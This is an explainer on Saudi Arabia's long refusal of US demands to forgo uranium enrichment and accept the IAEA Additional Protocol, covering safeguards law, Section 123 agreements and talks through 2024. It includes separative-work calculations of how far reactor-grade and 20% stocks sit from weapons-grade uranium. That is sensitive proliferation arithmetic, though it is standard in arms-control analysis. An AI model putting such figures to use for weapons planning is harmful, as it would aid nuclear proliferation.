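# Saudi Arabia's refusal of uranium enrichment limits in US nuclear talks, and what it implies for conditions on AI chip sales

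## Uranium enrichment, inspections and US nuclear agreements

For more than a decade, Saudi Arabia sought nuclear cooperation with the United States but refused two US conditions: a promise never to enrich uranium, and wider access for international inspectors. In July 2026 the two governments signed an agreement that contains neither, as the U.S. Department of Energy announced in *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). This history matters for setting conditions on sales of advanced AI chips because the same two governments negotiate those too. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's November 2025 visit listed both a nuclear agreement and an AI memorandum among the results.

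### Enrichment

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with a larger share of uranium-235, typically up to 5% according to the trade news service World Nuclear News in *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements*. Enrichment means raising that share, usually with gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders filled with uranium in gas form. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235, so operators pass the gas through many connected centrifuges.

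Weapons designers want uranium at about 90%, though the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favors strict nonproliferation terms, notes that a bomb can work with less. An operator gets there with the same kind of machine, by carrying on. (Reprocessing, which means separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, is the other route to bomb material. US conditions usually cover both, but the quarrel with Riyadh has mostly been about enrichment.)

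How much further the operator has to go is a matter of arithmetic, and the answer surprises most people. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. To make $P$ kilograms of product, an operator starts with $F$ kilograms of feed and ends up with $W$ kilograms of depleted waste, called tails. If $x_p$, $x_f$ and $x_w$ are the shares of uranium-235 in each, the work is

$$S = P\,V(x_p) + W\,V(x_w) - F\,V(x_f), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

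and, since no uranium disappears along the way,

$$F = P\,\frac{x_p - x_w}{x_f - x_w}, \qquad W = F - P.$$

Take 1 kg of 90% uranium, made from natural uranium at 0.711% with tails at 0.3%. The feed comes to 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218 kg, and the tails to about 217 kg. The function $V$ gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so

$$S \approx 1.758 + 217.2 \times 5.771 - 218.2 \times 4.869 \approx 193 \text{ SWU}.$$

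Now suppose the operator pauses on the way at 5%, keeping the tails at 0.3% throughout. The same 218 kg of feed yields 19.1 kg at 5%. Each kilogram requires 7.2 SWU, for a total of 137 SWU. The third row of the table shows the same calculation for a pause at 20%.

| Uranium-235 share | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
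| 5% (reactor fuel) | 19.1 kg | 137 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 90% (weapons) | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

The reason is that enrichment consists mostly of throwing uranium-238 away, and nearly all of it goes early. Between natural uranium and 5% the operator discards 199 of the 218 kg. Between 20% and 90% there are fewer than 4 kg left to discard. So a country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has already done seven-tenths of the work toward weapons uranium, and one with a stock at 20% has done nine-tenths. (Both percentages come back as ceilings in the 2026 agreement.)

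Enrichment capacity matters as much as the stock of enriched uranium. A plant that produces one tonne of 5% fuel does about 7,200 separative work units (SWU). The same work could instead produce about 37 kg of weapons uranium at 90%.

These figures measure only machine effort. An operator at a plant under inspection would have to do the final enrichment either in front of inspectors or at a site they do not visit. The Arms Control Association points out that centrifuges fit into small or underground sites, and that Iran and North Korea both showed how hard a covert plant is to find. Detection therefore depends heavily on what inspectors are allowed to examine.

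### What the treaty allows and what inspectors may see

Saudi Arabia joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1988 as a state without nuclear weapons, promising not to make or acquire any. Article IV preserves every member's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as it keeps that promise. The article doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing, but AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Arab Gulf states, reads the treaty as allowing all members to do both for civilian use under inspection. The Arms Control Association agrees that Riyadh may legally enrich on those terms. American negotiators who asked for a ban were therefore asking Saudi Arabia to give up something the treaty allows.

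In return for that freedom, Article III obliges each state without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Saudi Arabia's took effect in January 2009, and the IAEA published the text as *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009). Under this agreement, the Saudi government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports the stock, and every change in it, to the agency. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own counts and measurements, use seals and surveillance to monitor the material between visits, and calculate how much, if any, is "unaccounted for".

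Inspectors have less access than the word "comprehensive" suggests. On routine inspections they may see only the records and "strategic points" that both sides have agreed on beforehand. They must give the Saudi government 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others. An enrichment plant that stays at reactor grade requires a week's notice, although the agency may make some of its routine visits unannounced. If the agency finds the Saudi account inadequate, it may seek a special inspection elsewhere, but it can enter additional locations only "in agreement with Saudi Arabia". Disputes over access go to the agency's Board of Governors or to arbitrators, and the board can call for action without delay if it finds the matter urgent. The agency does not audit uranium mines or ore processing, apart from receiving reports on certain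 imports and exports.

Until 2024 even this agreement barely applied, because Saudi Arabia also had a small quantities protocol. This annex, for states with little or no nuclear material, suspends nearly all the agreement's working provisions, including the opening inventory, regular reports and inspections. The suspension lasts as long as the state keeps nuclear material out of any nuclear facility and holds less than certain amounts, including 1 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium and 10 tonnes of natural uranium. By the arithmetic above, 10 tonnes would be feed for about 46 kg of weapons uranium. The immediate risk was limited because the kingdom had no enrichment plant and would have lost the exemption as soon as it put uranium into one. The more practical weakness was that the protocol suspended the inspections the IAEA could have used to confirm that Saudi Arabia still qualified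 for the exemption.

Saudi Arabia rescinded the protocol in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). (The Arms Control Association gives 2024 as the year of the comprehensive safeguards agreement itself, which is a mistake: that agreement was already fifteen years old.)

Even a full audit can miss undeclared nuclear work, because it starts from what the state has declared. This became obvious in the early 1990s, when Iraq's and North Korea's secret weapons work came to light despite the standard inspections. The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, finalized in 1997, which each state may accept or decline. Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol has to tell the agency about its uranium mines, centrifuge workshops, fuel-cycle research that uses no uranium, relevant imports,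 and nuclear plans for the next ten years.

A state with an Additional Protocol must also give inspectors wider access. Inspectors may ask to see places the state never declared, and the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* lists the notice for "[a]ny location specified by the Agency" as at least 24 hours. The notice is two hours for some inspections at declared facilities. Inspectors can also take environmental samples to look for traces of unreported work.

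The comprehensive safeguards agreement lets the IAEA judge whether declared material has gone missing, and the Additional Protocol gives it a much better basis for judging whether anything is undeclared. The protocol, rather than the basic audit of declared material, is therefore the relevant tool for detecting a covert centrifuge plant, which is what people fear most from a country that knows how to enrich uranium. It is no guarantee, because a country can stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021 after applying one under the 2015 nuclear deal.

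### Section 123 and the role of Congress

Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, American companies may export reactors, their critical parts or their fuel only to a country that has a framework agreement with Washington, known as a 123 agreement. The agreement doesn't guarantee a sale, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must still license the exports. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for Congress, describes the conditions that the law attaches to every such agreement. The most relevant here is a consent right, which requires the partner to get US approval before it enriches or reprocesses material that came from the United States or was produced with American equipment.

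The US consent right covers only American material and technology. If Saudi Arabia bought an American reactor, it could not reprocess the used fuel without US permission. But the right would not apply if Saudi Arabia mined its own uranium and enriched it in a plant that used no American technology. The Atomic Energy Act does not require partners to forgo such plants, so the United States can get that commitment only by negotiating for it.

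Once the two governments agree on a text, Congress has 90 days of "continuous session" to review it. The first 30 are for consultation with the foreign affairs committees of both chambers, and the next 60 are for review by Congress as a whole. The count includes weekends but excludes days on which either chamber has adjourned for more than three days. Kerr and Nikitin add that only an adjournment authorized by a resolution of both chambers pauses the count, so it continues through a recess broken up by brief formal sittings. Under the statute, which the House Manual reprints in *Atomic Energy Act Provisions on Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, continuity is broken only when a two-year Congress adjourns for the last time. The review of any agreement still pending then has to start again in the next Congress.

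If the president has exempted an agreement from any of the legal conditions, it takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it. An agreement without an exemption, such as the Saudi one, takes effect at the end of the 90 days unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. Such a resolution can easily reach the floor, because a committee that has not acted on it after 45 days loses control of it. But the president can veto it, so opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to stop an agreement that the president has just approved.

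Congress can also allow an agreement but pass a law that puts conditions on the exports, as it did with China. President Reagan submitted the first US-China agreement in 1985, and Congress barred export licenses under it until the president certified that China met certain nonproliferation terms. Lawmakers added restrictions after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and the agreement was not implemented until March 1998. Such conditions can delay exports for years, but here too Congress has to override a veto if the president objects.

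### The gold standard

A 123 agreement meets the "gold standard" if the partner gives up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory, regardless of who supplied the material or equipment. The phrase comes from a State Department spokesman, who used it in 2010 to describe the agreement the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had signed in 2009. Under that agreement, the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory", and the United States may end cooperation if it does.

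Bans on domestic enrichment are rare in US 123 agreements, although the name "gold standard" suggests a norm and World Nuclear News wrote as though earlier agreements generally included them. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, counts 26 agreements in force as of September 2026 and finds that two, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the standard. Kerr and Nikitin describe the UAE's terms as found in no other US agreement, which would leave only one. Washington has known for years that it could not get the ban everywhere, and in December 2013 the Obama administration announced, after a review, that it would decide country by country. Vietnam's 2014 agreement only states an intent, in the preamble, to buy fuel on the international market. Japan has long had advance consent to reprocess, and South Korea's agreement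 allows enrichment below 20% if a joint commission approves.

In all these cases, the partner was to use its own technology or a third party's. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

The Additional Protocol is a separate demand, and most US partners have accepted it without accepting any ban on enrichment. Members of Congress often include it in the "gold standard", and the UAE accepted both the protocol and the ban. Kerr and Nikitin report that 160 countries had signed an Additional Protocol by September 2026 and that 146 were in force. Among the 25 partners in their table of active 123 agreements (one of them is Euratom, the European nuclear community), only Argentina and Brazil have no protocol, and those two have a regional inspection arrangement. Menton writes that Washington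 has required the protocol of its nuclear partners since the George W. Bush administration.

Congress has partly written both demands into law. The Congressional Research Service reports that from fiscal year 2020 to 2025, Congress limited the use of money from the Export-Import Bank, the US export credit agency, for nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia until the kingdom accepted the wider inspections and gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Of the two demands, however, only the Additional Protocol is part of the procedure for new 123 agreements in general. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, if the partner has no Additional Protocol in force, the president must submit a report justifying the agreement and wait 90 days before sending Congress the assessment that a new 123 agreement needs.

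Even officials confuse the Additional Protocol with the gold standard. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who signed the Saudi agreement, told a press conference that only two US nuclear partners had adopted the Additional Protocol. Menton points out that only two have not. Wright had apparently cited the figure for the gold standard. The distinction matters when judging the Saudi refusal, because almost no US partner had accepted the enrichment ban that Riyadh turned down, while its refusal of the Additional Protocol was a request for an exception that only Argentina and Brazil still had.

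## 2008 to 2020: how the Saudi refusal took shape

### The 2008 memorandum

Saudi Arabia at first said it did not intend to enrich uranium. On May 16, 2008, it signed a memorandum of understanding on nuclear energy with the United States. In the preamble of the signed text, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the kingdom stated that it intended to buy its fuel on "existing international markets" instead of enriching or reprocessing for itself. In the same clause, the United States stated its intent to support those markets so that Saudi reactors would have a reliable supply. The White House (2008) promised "safe, reliable fuel sources for energy reactors" and presented the kingdom as a nonproliferation model for the region.

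The Congressional Research Service notes that the memorandum was nonbinding, so the sentence had no legal force. The preamble also acknowledged the "essential role" of the Additional Protocol but did not indicate that Saudi Arabia would sign one. Still, the sentence is evidence about Saudi thinking in 2008, because a government that saw enrichment as a matter of principle would probably not have signed it. It also resembles the nonbinding statement that Washington later accepted from Vietnam.

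### The UAE's pledge and the talks of 2012

The UAE went much further a year later, giving up enrichment and reprocessing to calm fears about proliferation. According to Squassoni (2023), in *Nuclear Mirage*, a history of US nuclear cooperation in the region, the Gulf states had looked into a joint nuclear program in 2007, but by 2009 the UAE and Saudi Arabia had each decided to go alone. The UAE's pledge gave American negotiators an example to cite in talks with Saudi Arabia.

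US negotiators also had a reason not to accept weaker limits from Saudi Arabia. In a minute attached to the 2009 agreement, Washington promised the UAE terms "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other US partner in the Middle East. If another partner gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for talks on amending its own. Squassoni finds a similar promise in Egypt's 1981 agreement. Allowing enrichment in Saudi Arabia would therefore give at least one neighbor grounds to reopen a pledge Washington had already secured.

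The main record of the Saudi talks is *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The record is incomplete and comes entirely from the American side. The State and Energy departments withheld most of what the auditors asked for. State also ignored their requests for help in arranging interviews in Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi ambassador did not answer their letter. The auditors relied on documents and on interviews with more than 30 former officials, congressional staff, industry representatives and outside experts.

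Formal talks began in 2012. The Americans brought a draft containing the nine conditions that the Atomic Energy Act requires. Officials of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that handles weapons and nonproliferation, said the Saudis accepted "the vast majority" of them. About three pages of text remained open, and the same disagreements were unresolved in January 2020.

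Lower-level contacts continued, with mixed results. In December 2013 a company applied for US permission to share nuclear technology with the kingdom. The State Department asked the Saudi government for the usual nonproliferation assurances and got no adequate response, so the company got its application back without approval in July 2016.

By then Riyadh had a new argument, that Washington was asking a partner to give up enrichment just after allowing an adversary to continue it. In 2015 the United States and other powers had reached a nuclear deal that gave Iran sanctions relief in exchange for temporary limits on its enrichment, but did not require it to stop.

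### The first Trump administration

In July 2017 the Saudi cabinet approved a national atomic energy plan that included large reactors, small reactors and work on the fuel cycle. In October the kingdom asked suppliers from five countries, including the United States, about building its first nuclear power plant. The Trump administration was keen to cooperate, and GAO counted at least seven interagency meetings on Saudi nuclear cooperation between March 2017 and January 2018. From December 2017 to February 2019, the energy secretary signed seven authorizations that let companies share nuclear technology with the kingdom. This sharing did not require a 123 agreement.

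Officials were less consistent on the two conditions. In November 2017 the nominee for the State Department's top nonproliferation post described the gold standard to senators as a "desired outcome" that the law did not require. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo sounded firmer in May 2018. He testified that Washington had told the Saudis it wanted a gold standard agreement, which would not let them enrich, and added, "That is simply all I've asked of Iran, as well." Negotiators had met in London that March for the first formal round since 2012, but they made no progress on the open issues and left the draft unchanged.

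The United States stated its position most clearly in 2019. In June, Energy Secretary Rick Perry told a House committee that there would be no agreement unless Saudi Arabia signed an Additional Protocol. On September 4 he repeated that demand in a letter to his Saudi counterpart, Khalid al-Falih, and added that the kingdom had "to forgo any enrichment and reprocessing for the term of the agreement". The second demand was not public at first, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Policy Still Far from Adequate* criticized the administration for asking only for the protocol. The association added a correction after Bloomberg reported the rest of the letter a day later.

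A ban "for the term of the agreement" ends when the agreement does. Reuters noted, in the Manila Bulletin's *US senators urge Trump administration to end nuclear talks with Saudis*, that Perry did not say how long the term would be. GAO took the letter and former officials' comments as a sign that Washington might accept a temporary restriction. Those officials saw this as a way to gain time for a lasting solution. One of GAO's interviewees suggested that the idea was a response to Saudi complaints about the Iran deal, whose limits on enrichment were also temporary. Another thought that it would neither attract the Saudis nor help the United States, because Washington would have less leverage once an agreement was in force and the reactors were built. The objection about leverage is hard to answer, because by the time the ban expired, the kingdom would already have much of what it had wanted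 from the deal.

It was unclear whether Perry spoke for the government, because State and Energy officials would not tell GAO whether the State Department, which by law conducts these negotiations, had authorized his letter. In November 2019 four Democratic senators asked Dan Brouillette, Perry's designated successor, whether he agreed with the letter, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Goals Unclear for Saudi Nuclear Deal*.

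Riyadh made its own position public within days. On September 8, King Salman replaced al-Falih as energy minister with one of his sons, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman. The next day, the prince told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, "We want to go for the full cycle", from producing uranium to enriching and using it. He added that the kingdom was proceeding "cautiously" and starting with two reactors (Bugos, 2019, *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Enrich Uranium*). Brouillette, then deputy energy secretary, still hoped for strict inspections and a pledge never to enrich or reprocess, according to Israel Hayom's *New Saudi energy minister says Riyadh wants to enrich uranium* (2019). But Dawn reported that month that Saudi officials had already said they would not sign a deal that ruled out either in the future.

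### What blocked an agreement

GAO concluded that the talks had stalled over both the Additional Protocol and the limits on enrichment and reprocessing. It also reported a third obstacle, which most accounts leave out. Some of the unresolved provisions were ones that the Atomic Energy Act itself requires, though GAO does not identify them. One may be the US consent right over enriching or reprocessing American-supplied material, but this is a guess. If so, Riyadh was also resisting a limit that the law requires in every new agreement unless the president grants an exemption.

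American officials told GAO in November 2019 that the talks had nevertheless progressed since 2012, because the Saudis now understood the US position better.

GAO's interviewees disagreed about whether Washington should have held out. Some favored an agreement because it would bar the kingdom from separating plutonium from American-supplied reactors without US consent, a restriction that other suppliers probably would not impose. Others feared that a deal without the extra conditions would show every future partner that the conditions were negotiable. Brookings, a Washington think tank, later argued for compromise because the Saudis had "firmly and repeatedly rebuffed" the gold standard under both Obama and Trump. Insisting on it, Brookings wrote, would leave Washington with no deal and no view into the Saudi program, while the kingdom bought its reactors from less demanding sellers. The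 Arms Control Association replied to this kind of argument in 2019 that lowering the American terms would lower them for everyone. Both sides have a point, but Brookings' argument depends on Riyadh being ready to buy elsewhere, and by 2020 it had not signed a contract for a power reactor with anyone.

### The Saudi case for enrichment

Parts of the Saudi case for refusing enrichment limits are strong. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to enrich for peaceful purposes under inspection, and most US nuclear partners have never promised not to enrich. The United States accepted enrichment in Iran, so a ban on Saudi Arabia would treat a partner worse than a country that had built its plants in secret. Saudi Arabia also has uranium deposits that it could turn into fuel for its own reactors and for export. No government can be sure what it will need in thirty years, or whether foreign suppliers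 will still be willing to sell.

Saudi Arabia is correct that the treaty leaves it free to enrich, but the treaty does not oblige the United States to sell reactors to a country that enriches. The UAE had the same right and traded it for American cooperation.

Parity with Iran was a powerful political argument for Riyadh, but the terms of the 2015 deal weakened it. Iran had accepted temporary limits on enrichment, applied the Additional Protocol, and allowed verification that went beyond it. When Prince Abdulaziz spoke in 2019, Iran was still applying the protocol, while Saudi Arabia was exempt from nearly all routine inspection, so real parity would have meant more inspectors in the kingdom. The Saudi complaint about enrichment gained force over time, however. The United States left the deal in 2018 and demanded that both countries forgo enrichment, but Iran kept enriching and announced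 in January 2020 that it would no longer observe the deal's limits.

Saudi Arabia's weakest argument for enrichment is that it has uranium of its own. Prince Abdulaziz said in 2019 that the kingdom had 5 percent of the world's uranium resources, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia looks to enrich domestic uranium for nuclear programme*. The World Nuclear Association's *Supply of Uranium* puts the world's known resources at 5,925,700 tonnes as of 2023, counting only uranium that miners could recover for up to $130 a kilogram. Five percent of that would be about 296,000 tonnes. Yet Saudi Arabia is not among the fourteen countries listed by name, the smallest of which, Tanzania, has 57,700 tonnes. The unnamed countries have 324,900 tonnes in total, and Saudi Arabia would need about nine-tenths of that for the prince's figure to be true.

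The figures come from the "Red Book", a survey published every two years by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly rich countries. According to the Arms Control Association, the 2022 edition judged that Saudi deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine, and other deposits were only inferred. In an extract of the next edition from the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, newly added Saudi resources appear only when the cost ceiling rises to $260 a kilogram. Further exploration could still find better deposits. Even then, a country that mines uranium does not have to enrich it. Brookings suggested that the kingdom could convert its ore into gas at home, ship the gas to the United States for enrichment, and then use or sell the product.

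Saudi Arabia also has no power reactor to fuel, and its plans to acquire reactors have shrunk. Squassoni writes that officials first announced 16 reactors by 2032, which would supply a fifth of the country's electricity. By 2018 the target date had moved to 2040, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018), and by 2023 the kingdom expected to buy only two large reactors. Squassoni considers the kingdom's interest in making fuel out of proportion to a program of that size.

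Exports would be one way to justify a larger plant. In January 2023 Prince Abdulaziz said the kingdom would make fuel "for our national use and of course, for export" (Caggiano 2023, *Saudi Arabia Aiming for Complete Nuclear Fuel Cycle*). Brookings calls this a risky business decision because a new Saudi plant would have to win customers from established, highly efficient enrichers.

The remaining Saudi arguments are sovereignty and the fear of a fuel cutoff. Squassoni gives a reason to take the fear seriously. Iran once bought a stake in Eurodif, a European enrichment company, and the investment went badly enough to put Riyadh off a similar one. But a country with two reactors can protect itself more cheaply by stockpiling fuel and buying from several suppliers than by enriching uranium itself. The sovereignty argument is also stronger against a permanent ban than against Perry's version,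 which would have ended with the agreement. Sovereignty is still the strongest part of the Saudi case, because it does not depend on forecasts about ore or customers. Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the option to enrich, which raises the question of what it might use enrichment for.

### The hedging explanation

Many outside observers think Riyadh wants enrichment as a hedge: it would have the means to make bomb material without having decided to build a bomb, and could move quickly if it ever did decide. The evidence comes largely from Saudi leaders. In March 2018, the month of the London talks, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that the kingdom did not want a nuclear weapon, but "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible".

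GAO mentions reports of similar earlier statements by King Abdullah in 2009 and Prince Turki al-Faisal in 2012. Later in 2018, Foreign Minister Adel al-Jubeir said that if Iran acquired a nuclear "capability", "we will do everything we can to do the same". A capability is a lower threshold than a bomb, and an ambiguous one, since a country with centrifuges arguably has it already. In 2022 Prince Faisal bin Farhan, by then foreign minister, said that "all bets are off" if Iran gets an operational weapon, and the crown prince repeated his own warning in September 2023.

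Saudi Arabia officially maintains that its nuclear program is solely peaceful. The Arms Control Association, a severe critic of the deal, agrees that there is no evidence of illicit nuclear work or of any breach of the treaty. The people GAO interviewed disagreed about how to interpret the Saudi leaders' statements. Some saw them as a message to Iran, while others said that lower-level Saudi officials had also indicated an openness to nuclear weapons.

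An enrichment plant built to fuel civilian reactors would also give its owner the option of making weapons. Large reactors typically use about 25 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, so the two planned reactors would probably need about 50 tonnes. The enrichment work for each tonne could instead produce about 37 kg of weapons-grade uranium. A plant just big enough to supply both reactors could therefore produce around 1,850 kg a year if its operators reconfigured it and had enough natural uranium.

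The hedging explanation also accounts for Saudi Arabia's refusal of the Additional Protocol, which the commercial explanation does not. The arguments about ore, fuel and exports give no reason to keep inspectors out of mines and workshops, and an exporter could reassure customers more easily with the protocol in force. Riyadh may have had other reasons for refusing. Squassoni suggests that it might resent accepting the protocol while Iran had none in force, although that was not yet the situation in 2019. The Saudis may also have been holding the protocol back as something to trade. But together, the fuel plans, the refusal of wider inspections and the repeated promise to match Iran look more like a hedge than an energy policy.

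In 2020 Western officials told the press that China had helped Saudi Arabia build a mill for turning uranium ore into yellowcake, the concentrate that enrichment starts from. The Saudi authorities denied it. The Congressional Research Service writes that the kingdom's existing safeguards agreement would require it to declare such a mill. GAO says that this duty comes from the Additional Protocol and that the basic agreement does not cover ore processing. GAO's reading fits the text of the Saudi agreement better. If the protocol had been in force, the kingdom would have had to report any such mill, and the IAEA could have asked to see it.

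### The inspection record to 2024

Saudi Arabia took a long time to accept even basic inspections. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1988 but did not sign its comprehensive safeguards agreement until June 16, 2005, and the agreement took effect on January 13, 2009, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026). The 2008 memorandum with the United States may have helped bring about the last step, because it allowed cooperation to begin only once a safeguards agreement was in force. The agreement took effect eight months after the memorandum was signed. The timing does not prove that the condition worked, but Saudi Arabia did meet a small, specific demand tied to something it wanted.

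The agreement came with the small quantities protocol, an annex that suspended most of it. Western governments had lobbied against this exemption in 2005, but the Saudis refused to compromise, according to VOA's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Reach Agreement Limiting Nuclear Inspections*. The IAEA's board approved it anyway. The board "had no choice" because the kingdom met the criteria, as 75 other countries already did, the Associated Press reported in Fox News' *IAEA exempts Saudis from nuke inspections*. In Arab News' *Nuclear Pact Was Signed at Riyadh's Initiative*, the Saudi official Kurdi said that no member had asked for greater inspections at the board meeting. Both accounts can be true if the lobbying took place before the meeting. Few people at the time suspected the Saudis of wanting a bomb, and the worry was mostly about the exemption itself.

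That same year the board decided that the standard text of the small quantities protocol was a weakness in the inspection system and approved a stricter version. Saudi Arabia kept the old one (Ahmad 2024, *Small Quantities Protocol to Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement*). The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether countries with the old text keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. So the whole time Washington was asking for the Additional Protocol, Riyadh had not yet put the ordinary inspections into practice.

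Prince Abdulaziz announced in September 2023 that the kingdom would give up the exemption. Little happened at first, according to VOA, and the kingdom did not make the formal request until July 2024. An exchange of letters rescinding the small quantities protocol entered into force on December 31, 2024, according to the IAEA's circular. The 2009 agreement then applied in full.

The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* described the 2023 announcement as a concession in the diplomacy of the time. The kingdom gave up little, because the exemption would have ended anyway once it loaded fuel into any reactor, and the small research reactor an Argentine company had built for it lacked only fuel. Saudi Arabia still had no Additional Protocol in 2024, when it presented the step to the IAEA as preparation for its first nuclear power plant.

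### Congress responds

Members of Congress learned about much of this late. Committee staff told GAO that they had heard of developments from the press or from industry, and one former staff member had read about the London talks in an article days before they began. After those talks, the two foreign affairs committees apparently went more than a year without a briefing. The administration gave contradictory excuses. According to one committee staff member, officials said they did not have to keep the committee informed because no negotiations were under way. At a hearing, though, an official said he could not discuss the negotiations because they were ongoing. Meanwhile, the House Oversight Committee was investigating allegations that Trump officials had pushed for American companies to build Saudi reactors without a 123 agreement. Many members had also turned against the kingdom over the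 murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi by Saudi agents in October 2018.

In early 2019 the Republican senator Marco Rubio and the Democratic senator Edward Markey introduced a bill on nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia, and Brad Sherman and Ted Yoho introduced a companion bill in the House. Nuclear cooperation agreements normally take effect unless Congress blocks them. The bill's most powerful provision would have required a majority vote in each chamber to approve a Saudi agreement, so either chamber could have stopped one by not acting.

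The bill also named three conditions: a truthful Saudi account of Khashoggi's death, a commitment to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and adoption of the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association wrote in 2026 that the bill would have required the last two. In 2019 the association had described them more precisely, as steps that Congress believed should come before any approval. The vote would have given Congress some power to act on that belief, but the bill never became law.

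Congress enacted a narrower measure, Section 1264 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. It requires the president to justify in a report any new agreement without the Additional Protocol. Until he files the report, he may not submit the Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, the State Department's analysis of the risks, and Congress cannot begin its review without that statement. The report does not need Congress's approval.

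The Arms Control Association overstates this provision in saying that it "essentially requires" the Additional Protocol, and the provision does not mention enrichment. The report and the 90-day wait make it somewhat harder politically to leave out the Protocol, and they give opponents time to organize. But a president willing to sign without the Protocol or a limit on enrichment needed only to file the report, as the second Trump administration did in November 2025.

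## 2021 to 2024: nuclear cooperation tied to Israel and a defense pact

### The Saudi price for recognizing Israel

As a candidate, Joe Biden had promised to make Saudi Arabia a "pariah" over the war in Yemen and the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, so a nuclear agreement seemed unlikely when he took office in January 2021. His administration changed course in 2022, when Russia's war on Ukraine, oil prices and China's advances in the Gulf made the kingdom harder to shun. Biden visited in July, but by October the two governments were quarreling in public over a Saudi-backed cut in oil production. That month, a "very senior Saudi official" surprised visitors from the Washington Institute by telling them what the kingdom would want in return for recognizing Israel.

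Saudi Arabia's requests became public in March 2023. It wanted security guarantees, help with a civilian nuclear program and fewer restrictions on American arms sales, according to an account carried by the Deccan Herald. In August, *Saudi Arabia's Nuclear "Asks"* (Henderson and Schenker, 2023) reported that the nuclear request included access to enrichment technology. In earlier talks, the kingdom had only refused to promise that it would never enrich uranium. Now it wanted the United States to build an enrichment plant, which Washington had never done for a state without nuclear weapons, and it was offering something unrelated to nuclear energy in return.

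Saudi Arabia was vague about what Israel would have to do for the Palestinians. Officially it still held to the 2002 Arab Peace Initiative, under which recognition of Israel comes after a Palestinian state, but people familiar with the talks thought it would settle for less. Asked for his terms in a September 2023 interview, the crown prince declined to give any and said he hoped for an outcome that would "ease the life of the Palestinians". In August, FDD (2023), a Washington think tank that favors pressure on Iran, noted that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had called such concessions a "check box".

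Some observers doubted the offer was real. Abdulaziz Alghashian, a Saudi researcher, said it might be a "rhetorical move" to leave Biden with the blame for refusing something Israel badly wanted. That reading was reasonable in March 2023, but it fits poorly with the fact that Saudi negotiators spent much of the next eighteen months drafting a treaty.

### Why both governments wanted one package

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes, to approve a treaty. Republicans were unlikely to give Biden a defense treaty with Saudi Arabia for its own sake, but many would support one that brought Israel recognition from the most powerful Arab state. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican who traveled between the three capitals to promote the deal, told The Jerusalem Post that it would not get enough votes without "an Israeli component".

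Axios' *U.S. and Saudi Arabia discuss security agreement separate from Israel mega-deal* (2024) reports that the White House made the same calculation about both the treaty and nuclear cooperation. A 123 agreement doesn't need a vote in Congress, but it can attract a damaging fight. Thomas Countryman, a former assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation who chaired the board of the Arms Control Association, thought the package was meant to prevent one. He said in the Quincy Institute's recorded panel *Will Biden's Saudi Security Pact Spark a Nuclear Arms Race?* (2024) that the nuclear part would meet much less criticism if Israel endorsed the whole deal. He added that nobody in the administration had told him so.

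Washington also wanted the deal to extend the Abraham Accords, keep the kingdom from moving closer to China, and give Biden leverage over Netanyahu. Martin Indyk, a former US ambassador to Israel, said Netanyahu "wants it badly, and he can only get it with Biden's help", and thought Biden could use that leverage to restrain Israel in the West Bank.

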